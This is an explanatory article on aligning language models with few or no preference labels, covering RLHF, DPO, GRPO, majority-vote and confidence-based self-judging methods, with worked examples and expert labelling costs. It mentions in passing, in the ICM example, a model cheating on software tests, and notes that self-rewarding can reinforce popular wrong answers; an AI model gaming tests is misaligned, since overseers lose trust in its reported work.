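# Aligning language models with few or no preference labels by having them judge their own reasoning

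## What preference labels do, and why expert fields have few

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which gives it fluency and broad knowledge but does not teach it to answer questions the way users want. A later stage, usually called alignment, teaches it that. The standard method uses preference labels. To make one, a person reads two answers to the same question and records which is better. Training then pushes the model towards the kind of answer people chose. Companies that build general chatbots can buy these labels in bulk from contract workers, but a model for doctors or lawyers needs labels from doctors or lawyers, whose time usually costs far more.

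Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let the model do some of the judging. In self-judging, the model writes several answers to a question, each with its reasoning, and scores them without outside help. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. How far self-judging can replace experts depends on what the experts' labels contribute in ordinary training.

### Tokens, entropy and reasoning chains

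A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. If the tokens in a three-token answer have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the model has a 0.36 chance of writing that answer. These products become tiny for long texts, so the formulas below use logarithms. The term policy, from reinforcement learning, means the model seen as a probability distribution over possible answers.

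Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are at one step:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose there are only four. If their probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17. If each has probability 0.25, the entropy is 1.39, the maximum for four options. Low entropy means high confidence, but Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Less Data Approximates More* that a model can stay confident throughout a mistaken line of reasoning.

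A reasoning chain is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer, together with that answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that large models do better on many problems when the prompt contains a few worked examples. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they also showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

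Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains that reached the right answer to a maths problem, and found 48 of them sound. A right answer is therefore fair evidence of sound reasoning in arithmetic, but weaker evidence on a multiple-choice exam, where a poor chain can reach the right letter by luck. When a model writes several chains for the same question, each one is a candidate.

### From comparisons to a trained model

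*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The OpenAI team worked with GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors.

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This data set held about 13,000 prompts.
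2. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer of a pair people would prefer.
3. The policy answered another 31,000 prompts, for which there were no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifted the policy towards answers with high scores.

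Contractors preferred the largest resulting model to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

The reward model rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that the person chooses A is 0.73. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same result. Training adjusts the scores to reduce a loss, −ln P, where P is the probability given to the choice the person made. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, and the correction is larger in the second case.

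A policy trained only to maximize the reward model's score soon produces text unlike the reward model's training data. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty from the score that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the policy before this stage. A constant, β, sets the strength of the penalty.

This arrangement takes a lot of memory because PPO needs four models loaded at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that estimates how much reward to expect (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). Two later methods need fewer models, and most work on self-judging builds on one or the other.

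Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without both the reward model and the value model, and keeps only the policy and the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the policy that best balances reward against the penalty gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. They solved this for the reward r. It equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the reference probability, plus a term that depends only on the question. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same question, so that extra term cancels. For a preferred answer W and a rejected answer L, with π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model, this leaves

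loss = −ln σ( β [ ln(π(W)/π₀(W)) − ln(π(L)/π₀(L)) ] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training has doubled the probability of W and halved that of L, and β is 0.5. The expression inside σ is then 0.69, σ gives 0.67, and the loss falls to 0.41. Had the probabilities moved the opposite way, the loss would be 1.10. The size of each update depends on how wrongly the policy currently orders the pair, so pairs it already orders correctly have less effect.

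Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes only the value model. The policy writes a group of candidates for each question, 64 of them in that work, and a scorer gives each a reward. The method then compares each candidate with its own group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four candidates have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the rewarded candidate has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the rewarded candidate and lowers it for tokens in the other three.

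As a side effect, dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on questions that nearly all candidates get right or nearly all get wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. If one candidate among 64 is correct, it receives an advantage of +7.9, but if 32 are correct, each receives +1. If all 64 receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

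The DPO loss and the GRPO advantage are calculated the same way regardless of who made the choice or gave the reward. A developer can therefore replace the human label with the model's own score and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. Training will then reinforce the score's mistakes as readily as its correct judgements. *DeepSeekMath* warns that the algorithms use the reward signal as if it were always correct, although even PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of judgements on steps in maths solutions, has errors in roughly 20% of its annotations.

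### Why expert labels are scarce

Ma and colleagues write that data are short in high-stakes fields because confidentiality and legal liability restrict collection, labelling depends on expensive specialists, and institutions differ in their practices, which makes their labels inconsistent. They give no figures for these problems, but other groups have published some.

In medicine, the time and cost of labeling vary widely. *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a physician needed about 30 minutes to assess one pair of answers against a detailed checklist, and was paid $4 per pair. At that pace, a single comparison for each of the 33,000 prompts in the OpenAI work would take 16,500 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work for one doctor. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took much less time per pair. It collected labels from three physicians on each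 of 7,034 pairs, and had physicians revise a checklist for every pair, in 632 hours. At $24 an hour, the work cost $15,172.80, or about $2.16 a pair.

Lawyers cost more. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers make 1,530 comparisons of legal work products and a similar number of checklist scores. Many of the lawyers worked pro bono, so the researchers imputed a value of about $48,500 to the time, using $1,000 an hour for lawyers at large firms and $125 for the others. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, or $32 at the higher rate and $4 at the lower.

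That speed may also make the labels less informative. Better answers in this data set tended to be longer. When Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer, they estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answer was associated with length. Longer legal work may be better, but some of these labels may reflect little more than a quick judgment of length.

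Experts also disagree. The three physicians in the study by Lyu and colleagues were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time on average. The lawyers matched the majority of their colleagues 66.2% of the time, though they generally saw different versions of the answers. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among their contractors. By these figures, experts do not disagree much more than contract workers do about everyday prompts. But settling disagreements costs more with experts, since a majority vote needs at least three expert labels instead of one.

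Written criteria seem to help experts agree. Physicians who used the checklists of Geng and colleagues reached a weighted kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Physicians in the other study, who had no checklists, reached 0.47 on a related measure. In law, *LegalRewardBench* (2026), whose annotators followed a rubric, reports about 80% agreement in a double-blind check of 5% of its 1,331 pairs. However, experts have to write or check the criteria, which also takes their time.

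Labels from ordinary users are a poor substitute for experts' labels. Lyu and colleagues took their pairs from public data sets that already included users' preferences, and the physicians agreed with those preferences only 60 to 64% of the time.

*GEM* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) calls large preference sets "often unachievable" in medicine and law. A bill of $15,000 for 7,034 pairs suggests that this is too strong, at least where money is the only obstacle. But Lyu and colleagues used questions people had typed into public chatbots, and the legal tasks in *JudgmentBench* came with public documents, so neither group needed a hospital or a law firm to release its files. Their budgets therefore don't account for confidentiality, which may well be the larger problem for a model that has to work on real records.

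### Correctness, and what people want from an answer

A preference label combines information about whether an answer is correct with information about other qualities, such as caution. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Two answers correctly advise against it because the combination raises the risk of bleeding, but only one lists the signs of bleeding that call for urgent care. Both would count as right when checked against an answer label, meaning a known correct answer to the question. A doctor comparing them would probably choose the one with the list, and that choice carries information about caution that the answer label lacks.

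Geng and colleagues tested whether a model can learn one kind of information from the other. They trained a reward model on separate judgements of proficiency (accuracy and completeness), excellence (such as empathy) and safety. When they removed the safety data from training, its safety score fell from 90.3% to 79.2%, while its proficiency score fell only from 90.9% to 89.8%. The safety figures are less precise, because the benchmark has 230 safety pairs against 3,625 for proficiency. But the drop is large, and it shows that judgements of accuracy did not make up for the missing judgements of safety.

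Preferences can also conflict. Wang and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which researchers collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. A preference model trained on only one set did worse than chance on the other, but a single model learned both preferences when trained on the two sets together.

Some questions may have no answer that experts agree on. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians marked whether the choices in 50 clinical cases promoted a given value, violated it or left it untouched. On average, any two physicians agreed 59.0% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether the value was at stake at all.

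A model judging its own reasoning can partly check whether an answer is correct. When a question has one right answer, several chains of reasoning that reach the same result by different routes are some evidence for it. The model has no comparable check on caution or tone. If it habitually sounds too sure of itself, all its candidate answers will too, and their agreement is no evidence of what a doctor would want. The developer can ask the model to assess tone in writing, but it will apply a standard learned in earlier training. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure aligned the model with a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. A self-judging medical model that starts from such a system inherits that group's preferences, whether or not physicians share them.

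### Four situations that papers call low-label

Terms such as "few-shot" and "label-free" cover at least four different situations, and a result from one does not carry over automatically to another.

In the strictest case, developers have questions and no labels. Ma and colleagues describe a method for this case that uses the model's certainty about its own words as the reward in GRPO. They say that as training continues, certainty keeps rising but accuracy does not keep pace. "No labels" refers only to the new training run. If the starting model has been through RLHF, many thousands of human comparisons have already shaped it.

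Other developers have a few preference labels and want to get more use out of them. In the general-purpose experiments with GEM, a method by Zhao and colleagues, the model starts from 3,000 human comparisons and then ranks further reasoning chains itself. That set is small compared with the OpenAI data, but it would still be expensive to collect at a law firm's rates.

A developer may also have answer labels but no preference labels. Wang and colleagues use the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for training in which a candidate earns its reward by matching a known answer or passing a software test. One known answer can be used to mark every candidate the policy writes for that question, while a preference label covers only two particular texts. Answer labels suit exam questions in medicine. Much legal work has no answer key, and the outcome of a case is a poor substitute.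 Yang and colleagues observe that a strong brief can fail because the facts were bad. Papers that rely on answer labels sometimes describe their methods as free of human preference data, which is accurate, but the judgment of what is correct still comes from outside the model.

Finally, a project may use no new human labels and have another model score the answers. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, trace this to Constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers for harmlessness under principles that people wrote. Many later projects used GPT-4 as the judge. The scores come from a different and often stronger system, so this is not self-judging, and that system itself learned from human labels.

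*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) builds its preference pairs from the annotations of language-model judges. In a check across four judges, 91.7% of the pairs kept the same preferred answer and only 1.2% reversed. The models agreed well with one another, but lawyers may judge differently. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 make the same kind of comparisons as their lawyers, and its ranking of the answers had an average correlation of only 0.375 with the lawyers' ranking. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.611. Both figures are coarse because each task had only three quality levels to rank.

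## Sampling reasoning chains and scoring them by agreement

Nearly all self-judging methods start by sampling several candidates per question, and the simplest way to score them is a vote on the final answer. Voting needs no labels, but it requires varied candidates and a way to tell when two answers are the same.

### Drawing several candidates

A model that always writes its most probable next token, which is called greedy decoding, produces the same chain every time. Developers get varied chains by drawing tokens at random, and they control the randomness with a setting called temperature, T. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to one. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 1.2 they become 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13. When the temperature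 is low, the chains are nearly identical, so their agreement means little. A high temperature introduces mistakes that the model would not normally make. Experiments with voting mostly use values between 0.5 and 1.

More candidates make the vote more reliable but take more computing. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains per question, though they note that 5 or 10 give most of the gain. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, measured how closely votes tracked correctness on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The association, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.39 with two candidates, 0.80 with eight and 0.89 with sixteen. With only two candidates, few answers get more than one vote.

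The program also has to find the final answer in each chain, so prompts specify a format. Wang and colleagues had the model end with "The answer is" and, for arithmetic, took the first number after those words. Prasad and colleagues asked for boxed answers to competition problems and fixed data fields for logic puzzles. Mistakes at this step distort the vote. For example, a program that treats "0.5" and "1/2" as different answers will split the votes of chains that agree.

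### Why the most common answer is often right

Wang and colleagues coined the term "self-consistency" for majority voting over sampled chains. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy of PaLM, a large Google model, from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. In one of their example problems, a 60-mile bike trip has a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding gave 40. Two sampled chains gave the correct answer of 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by first placing the second stop at mile 45.

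With enough samples, the vote picks the answer the model is most likely to give, which can be right even when most chains are wrong. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.3 and seven wrong answers have 0.1 each, a single chain is right 30% of the time, but a vote over many chains is almost always right. On a yes/no question, all the wrong chains give the same answer, so voting helps only if each chain is right more than half the time. A vote of nine chains raises accuracy from 60% to 73%, but lowers it from 40% to 27%.

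The vote also depends only on the final answers. In another example from the same work, a chain contained inaccurate populations for two cities called Albany but still reached the correct answer. Training that rewards this chain will reinforce the inaccurate populations as well as the answer.

In 2022, self-consistency was a way to answer questions without changing the model. Wang and colleagues found that the share of chains reaching the majority answer rose with accuracy, and they suggested using those chains as training data. An early method called LMSI did this by fine-tuning the model to imitate them, and it made no use of the other chains.

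### ScPO: pairing the most and least common answers

Self-consistency preference optimization (ScPO), the method of Prasad and colleagues, uses both. It turns the votes into better/worse pairs for DPO.

1. The current model writes eight candidates for each maths question, or sixteen for each logic puzzle.
2. A program counts the votes. For maths, it drops the question if the top answer has less than half of them.
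3. It picks one chain with the most common answer as the preferred text and one with the least common answer as the rejected text.
4. Training multiplies the DPO loss for that pair by a weight, and adds a second term with the same weight that directly raises the probability of the preferred chain.

The weight is

w = (votes for preferred answer − votes for rejected answer) / number of candidates

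The updated model then starts a second round with a stricter threshold.

Suppose the question is how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 18 kg, at 15 mg per kg. Five of eight chains multiply correctly and get 270 mg. Two misplace the decimal point and get 27 mg, and one divides and gets 1.2 mg. The vote shares are 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%, so the question passes the threshold. ScPO pairs one of the 270 mg chains with the 1.2 mg chain and gives the pair a weight of (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. The two 27 mg chains are not used. In practice, the researchers also sampled eight extra chains at a temperature of 1.2 to find rejected ones, because a model's answers become more consistent as it is trained.

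They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GSM8K, on the harder competition problems of MATH, and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles. The figures below are percentage accuracies with greedy decoding after two rounds of training, except that training with the outside reward model ran for only one round on ZebraLogic.

| | GSM8K | MATH | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.2 | 14.5 | 11.6 |
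| Imitating majority chains (LMSI) | 56.7 | 17.0 | 16.8 |
| Pairs ranked by an outside reward model | 50.1 | 18.1 | 11.3 |
| ScPO | 63.9 | 19.7 | 18.1 |
| Pairs built from answer labels | 64.3 | 20.3 | – |

On both maths sets, ScPO came within a point of training with answer labels. The gain on MATH was small, however, and only about 600 of 6,700 questions passed the vote threshold in the first round. The vote filters out the hard questions, on which the model has most to learn. Raising the threshold from 50% to 70% gave cleaner pairs but left fewer than 700 of them, even with model-written questions included, and first-round accuracy fell from 17.4% to 14.8%, barely above the starting model.

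The ZebraLogic score was higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3's 17.2%. But the model had trained on the test puzzles, without their solutions, and most of the improvement came on easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%. On hard puzzles, it rose from 0.4% to 2.5%.

Prasad and colleagues call this version unsupervised, and its training pairs used no answer labels. But they used about 800 labelled questions from each maths set to tune settings and choose the best version of the model. Llama 3 Instruct, an already aligned model, generated the extra maths questions and was also the starting point for training on ZebraLogic. Anyone copying the maths procedure in another field would still need several hundred questions with known answers.

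### TTRL: rewarding a match with the majority

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which uses the vote to set the rewards for GRPO. The model writes 64 candidates for a question, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. A candidate earns 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the candidates, and the updated model writes the candidates for the next vote on that question.

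For simplicity, the table applies both methods to all eight chains from the paracetamol question. The mean TTRL reward is 0.625, with a standard deviation of 0.48.

| Final answer | Votes | Vote share | Role in ScPO | TTRL reward | TTRL advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 mg | 5 | 62.5% | preferred | 1 | +0.77 |
| 27 mg | 2 | 25% | unused | 0 | −1.29 |
| 1.2 mg | 1 | 12.5% | rejected | 0 | −1.29 |

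No number in the table depends on the correct dose. If five chains had made the decimal error and two had multiplied correctly, TTRL would have pushed the model towards 27 mg just as strongly.

The name refers to the training data, which are the benchmark's own questions without their answers. Zuo and colleagues then test the model on those same questions. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model, accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on a 500-question subset of MATH. On that subset, TTRL did almost as well as GRPO trained with the true answers. A single chain from a trained model could also beat the starting model's majority vote, which is possible because the votes improve as the model does. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on the others.

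There are reasons to discount the largest gains. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller relative, began with 25.9% on the easiest MATH questions and 22.3% on the hardest. Such a small gap suggests that something besides difficulty was holding it back. After training on the easiest questions, its answers to them shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 620, and its accuracy reached 71.2%. On the hardest it reached 39.2%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, measured 64.8% on MATH for the untrained 7B model under their own prompt and settings. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, cite evidence that even random rewards raise Qwen models' benchmark scores. They attribute this to leaked test data, a problem they say Llama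 models do not share. On the MATH subset, TTRL raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 48.6% to 63.7%, a more modest gain of 15 points.

TTRL also helped on AIME, where only 37% of the first pseudo-labels were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to a "lucky hit". When the pseudo-label is wrong and the wrong answers are scattered, most of them differ from it and so correctly receive a reward of 0. Counted this way, 92% of the rewards were correct at the start. That figure overstates how useful the rewards are. Suppose that, of 100 candidates, 17 share a wrong majority answer, 10 are correct, and the rest are scattered errors. The reward is correct for 73 of them, yet every candidate it reinforces is wrong. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that, over many updates, this kind of training tends to converge on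 whichever answer was most common at the start.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues look for agreement across a whole data set, rather than among answers to one question as voting does. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), takes a list of claims and searches for true/false labels that the model can easily predict from one another. A claim can be about correctness ("this solution is right") or preference ("response A is more helpful and harmless than response B"). The label on a preference claim is the model's own version of a preference label.

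ICM scores a set of labels by

U = αP − I

To calculate P, the model reads all the claims and labels except one claim's label, and gives a probability to that label. This is repeated for each claim, and P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I is the number of contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant α sets the balance between P and I. Without I, the search could score well by marking every claim true, since identical labels are easy to predict.

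Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. A consistent labelling marks exactly one claim in each pair as true, so there are four possible labellings. A model that has learned the ordinary meaning of "harmless" will predict the labels most easily if they favour honesty and correct code.

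Real data sets have too many possible labellings to try them all. The search starts by randomly labelling a few claims, typically eight. It then picks a claim, assigns the label the model finds most probable given the others, repairs any contradictions and recalculates U. It keeps changes that raise U and may keep ones that lower it, but less often as the drop gets larger and the search goes on. It can undo early mistakes by returning to earlier claims. When all the initial labels were wrong, final accuracy fell only moderately.

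The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the labels ICM found. The models had only been pretrained, so the results did not depend on earlier alignment training. In judging maths solutions, the model trained on ICM's labels scored 77.0%, compared with 78.1% when trained on true labels. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the scores were 90.9% and 92.0% respectively. On Alpaca, where the task is to pick the better of two chatbot responses, training on ICM's labels gave 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for people's preference labels. The human labels for Alpaca came from one crowd worker per pair, so this result is weak evidence of how ICM would compare with a panel of doctors.

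A larger test used ICM to label 5,000 response pairs with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. A reward model trained on those labels was then used to train a chat assistant. On average, this assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another of Anthropic's reward models scored the assistants, so human judgement affected the results only indirectly.

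Their direct comparison of reward models is more useful for a field with few labels. With Claude 4 Sonnet, a reward model trained on 5,000 ICM-labelled pairs beat one trained on 512 human-labelled pairs by 6%, but lost to one trained on 5,000 human-labelled pairs. Those 5,000 human labels would cost about $10,800 at the $2.16 a pair that Lyu and colleagues paid for physicians' work. A developer with that budget and a strong model may get better results by buying human labels.

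ICM can only find distinctions the model already makes. To show this, Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance. It would presumably also miss a law firm's unwritten rules about how to address a particular client. The basic search also needs all the labelled examples to fit in the model's input at once, about 160 for Alpaca. For longer texts, the researchers used a variant that fine-tunes the model on part of the labels and relabels the rest.

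A model can also sort examples by the wrong distinction. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort public statements by factual accuracy, but most methods sorted them by political leaning. They didn't test ICM, only a related method that uses less compute. But ICM also rewards any coherent labelling, so it is probably vulnerable to the same error.

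### Where agreement stops working

Agreement between chains is evidence that an answer is correct only if their errors do not coincide. All the chains come from one model trained on one body of text, so they can share a mistake. If most of that text predates a change in a treatment guideline, most of the chains may recommend the old drug. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training then rewards the popular wrong answer, which increases its share of the vote from round to round. It proposes checking answers with an outside tool. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the majority answer only when it meets a strict standard of consensus, and also marks some answers as ones to avoid. This guards against weak majorities, but not against a mistake that nearly every chain makes. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time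 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), there is still no formal account of when majority answers can be trusted as training labels.

Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as multiple-choice answers, doses or yes/no rulings. He et al. observe that many general tasks have no suitable rule for extracting and matching answers. If a model drafts eight letters of advice to a tenant facing eviction, all eight will differ and each will get one vote. ScPO would discard the question, while TTRL's published pseudo-code would reward whichever letter came first.

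Semantic clustering relaxes the requirement by grouping answers that mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues based a training method on it called entropy-minimized policy optimization (EMPO). A small language model checks whether two final answers imply each other, and answers that do go in the same cluster. Each candidate's reward is its cluster's share of the sample. In the paracetamol example, the rewards would be 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, with advantages of +0.76, −1.07 and −1.68. The 27 mg chains get a higher reward than the 1.2 mg chain, whereas TTRL would reward them equally. EMPO also calculates the entropy of the cluster shares, 0.90 here, and skips questions where it is very high or very low.

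Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 18,000 questions from fields such as physics and economics. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, rose from 32.1% to 50.1%, compared with 54.5% for GRPO with answer labels. But the untrained model reached 46.8% when the prompt contained five worked examples, so most of the gain was available without training. The method also relied on other models. The small model that compared answers was separate and had its own fine-tuning, and the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to filter out difficult questions. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the pairwise comparison with distances between numerical representations of the answers, but these representations also come from a separately trained model.

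Both systems compare short answers, and EMPO ignores the reasoning behind them. Clustering could show which of eight letters to the tenant recommend contesting the eviction. A lawyer would also want to know which ones mention the filing deadline, but letters with and without it could easily end up in the same cluster and get the same reward.

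## Scoring and filtering chains by the model's confidence

Voting fails on the eight letters to a tenant because no two of them match. A confidence score avoids this problem because a program can compute it for any text from the probability the model gives each token, without extracting an answer or comparing candidates. Developers use these scores to choose which chains or questions to train on, or as the reward itself. Both uses assume that the model is more confident when it is right, which is truer of some models and subjects than others.

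### Ways to measure confidence

The simplest measure is the probability of the whole chain, but this product shrinks as the chain gets longer. Developers therefore often use the average logarithm instead:

average log-probability = (1/n) Σ ln p(token)

Here n is the number of tokens in the chain. For the earlier three-token answer, with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the average is −0.34.

This measure uses only the tokens the model actually drew. Three others use the probabilities of all the tokens it could have drawn at each position, and then average over positions. One is entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where a low value means high confidence. Another is self-certainty, the distance from a uniform distribution:

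self-certainty = −(1/V) Σ ln(V × p)

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Self-certainty is zero when all tokens are equally likely, and it has no upper limit. The last measure is the gap between the two highest probabilities. In their collection of formulas used in this research, He and colleagues list one method that calculates the gap only over the tokens of the final answer.

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Multiplying each by V, which is 4 here, gives 2.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The natural logarithms of these are 1.03, −0.92, −0.92 and −0.92, and their average is −0.43. Self-certainty is the negative of this average, 0.43. The table compares this case with two others.

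| Probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty | Top-two gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.7, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.70 | 1.32 | 0.42 |

In the last row, the model gives almost no probability to two of the tokens, and the gap between the other two shrinks. Self-certainty triples, even though the model is less certain which of those two is right. If they are the names of two drugs, the gap is the better sign that the model might pick the wrong one. Real vocabularies often have more than 100,000 tokens, and self-certainty weights them all equally, so it depends mostly on how little probability the model gives to words that would make no sense at that point.

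All four measures mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model might assign a probability of 0.3 to "Give 270 mg" and 0.3 to "The dose is 270 mg". Its total probability for 270 mg is then at least 0.6, but neither sentence scores above 0.3.

One way around this is to ask the model whether its answer is correct and read the probability it assigns to "yes". *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) divides that probability by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the confidence is 0.75. This is still a confidence score rather than a written judgement, because the program reads the probabilities and ignores the text. Other methods, such as GEM with its two-part entropy score, combine measures.

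### Confidence as a filter

A filter drops candidates or questions that score below a cutoff. A stricter cutoff leaves fewer errors but also less training data. Suppose a loose cutoff keeps 700 questions and 80% of their pseudo-labels are correct, giving 560 correct labels and 140 errors. A stricter cutoff keeps 350 questions with 92% correct, giving 322 correct labels and 28 errors. It removes four-fifths of the errors, but also 238 correct labels. The discarded correct labels are likely to come from harder questions, which is also a drawback of ScPO's vote threshold.

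The right cutoff depends on the model. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) used about 1,270 questions to test models that return a probability for each option. With a cutoff of 0.90, a model called JEV kept 69% of its answers, and 1.7% of those were wrong. The answers kept by another model, Solar Decide, had almost the same average probability (0.979, against 0.982 for JEV), but 10.8% of them were wrong. A developer needs some questions with answer labels to find this difference, because it doesn't show in the probabilities alone.

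With some models, changing the cutoff also has little effect. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents whenever the model's confidence in an answer fell below a cutoff. With an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, raising the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions needing a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because most scores were close to 0 or 1. After they fine-tuned the model on correct answers, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

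*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ranks unlabelled questions by the model's uncertainty and asks annotators to label a small sample from across the ranking. It uses those labels to set the cutoffs for which questions to drop, which to train on with the model's own signals, and which to send to annotators. In one experiment, a model trained with 57.9% of the data and 29.3% of the annotations did better than one trained with full supervision.

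### Confidence as the only reward

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind GEM) replaced the reward in GRPO with self-certainty. Its method, Intuitor, samples several chains for each question (seven in the main experiment) and averages self-certainty over the tokens of each chain.

If four candidates score 14, 15, 15 and 16, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Scores of 14.99, 15, 15 and 15.01 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Intuitor therefore reinforces some chains and discourages others on almost every question, even when the scores barely differ or every candidate is wrong. TTRL, by comparison, makes no change when all the candidates agree.

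The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH questions. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last two columns are coding tests that the models were not trained on.

| | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Intuitor | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
| GRPO with majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| GRPO with answer labels | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |

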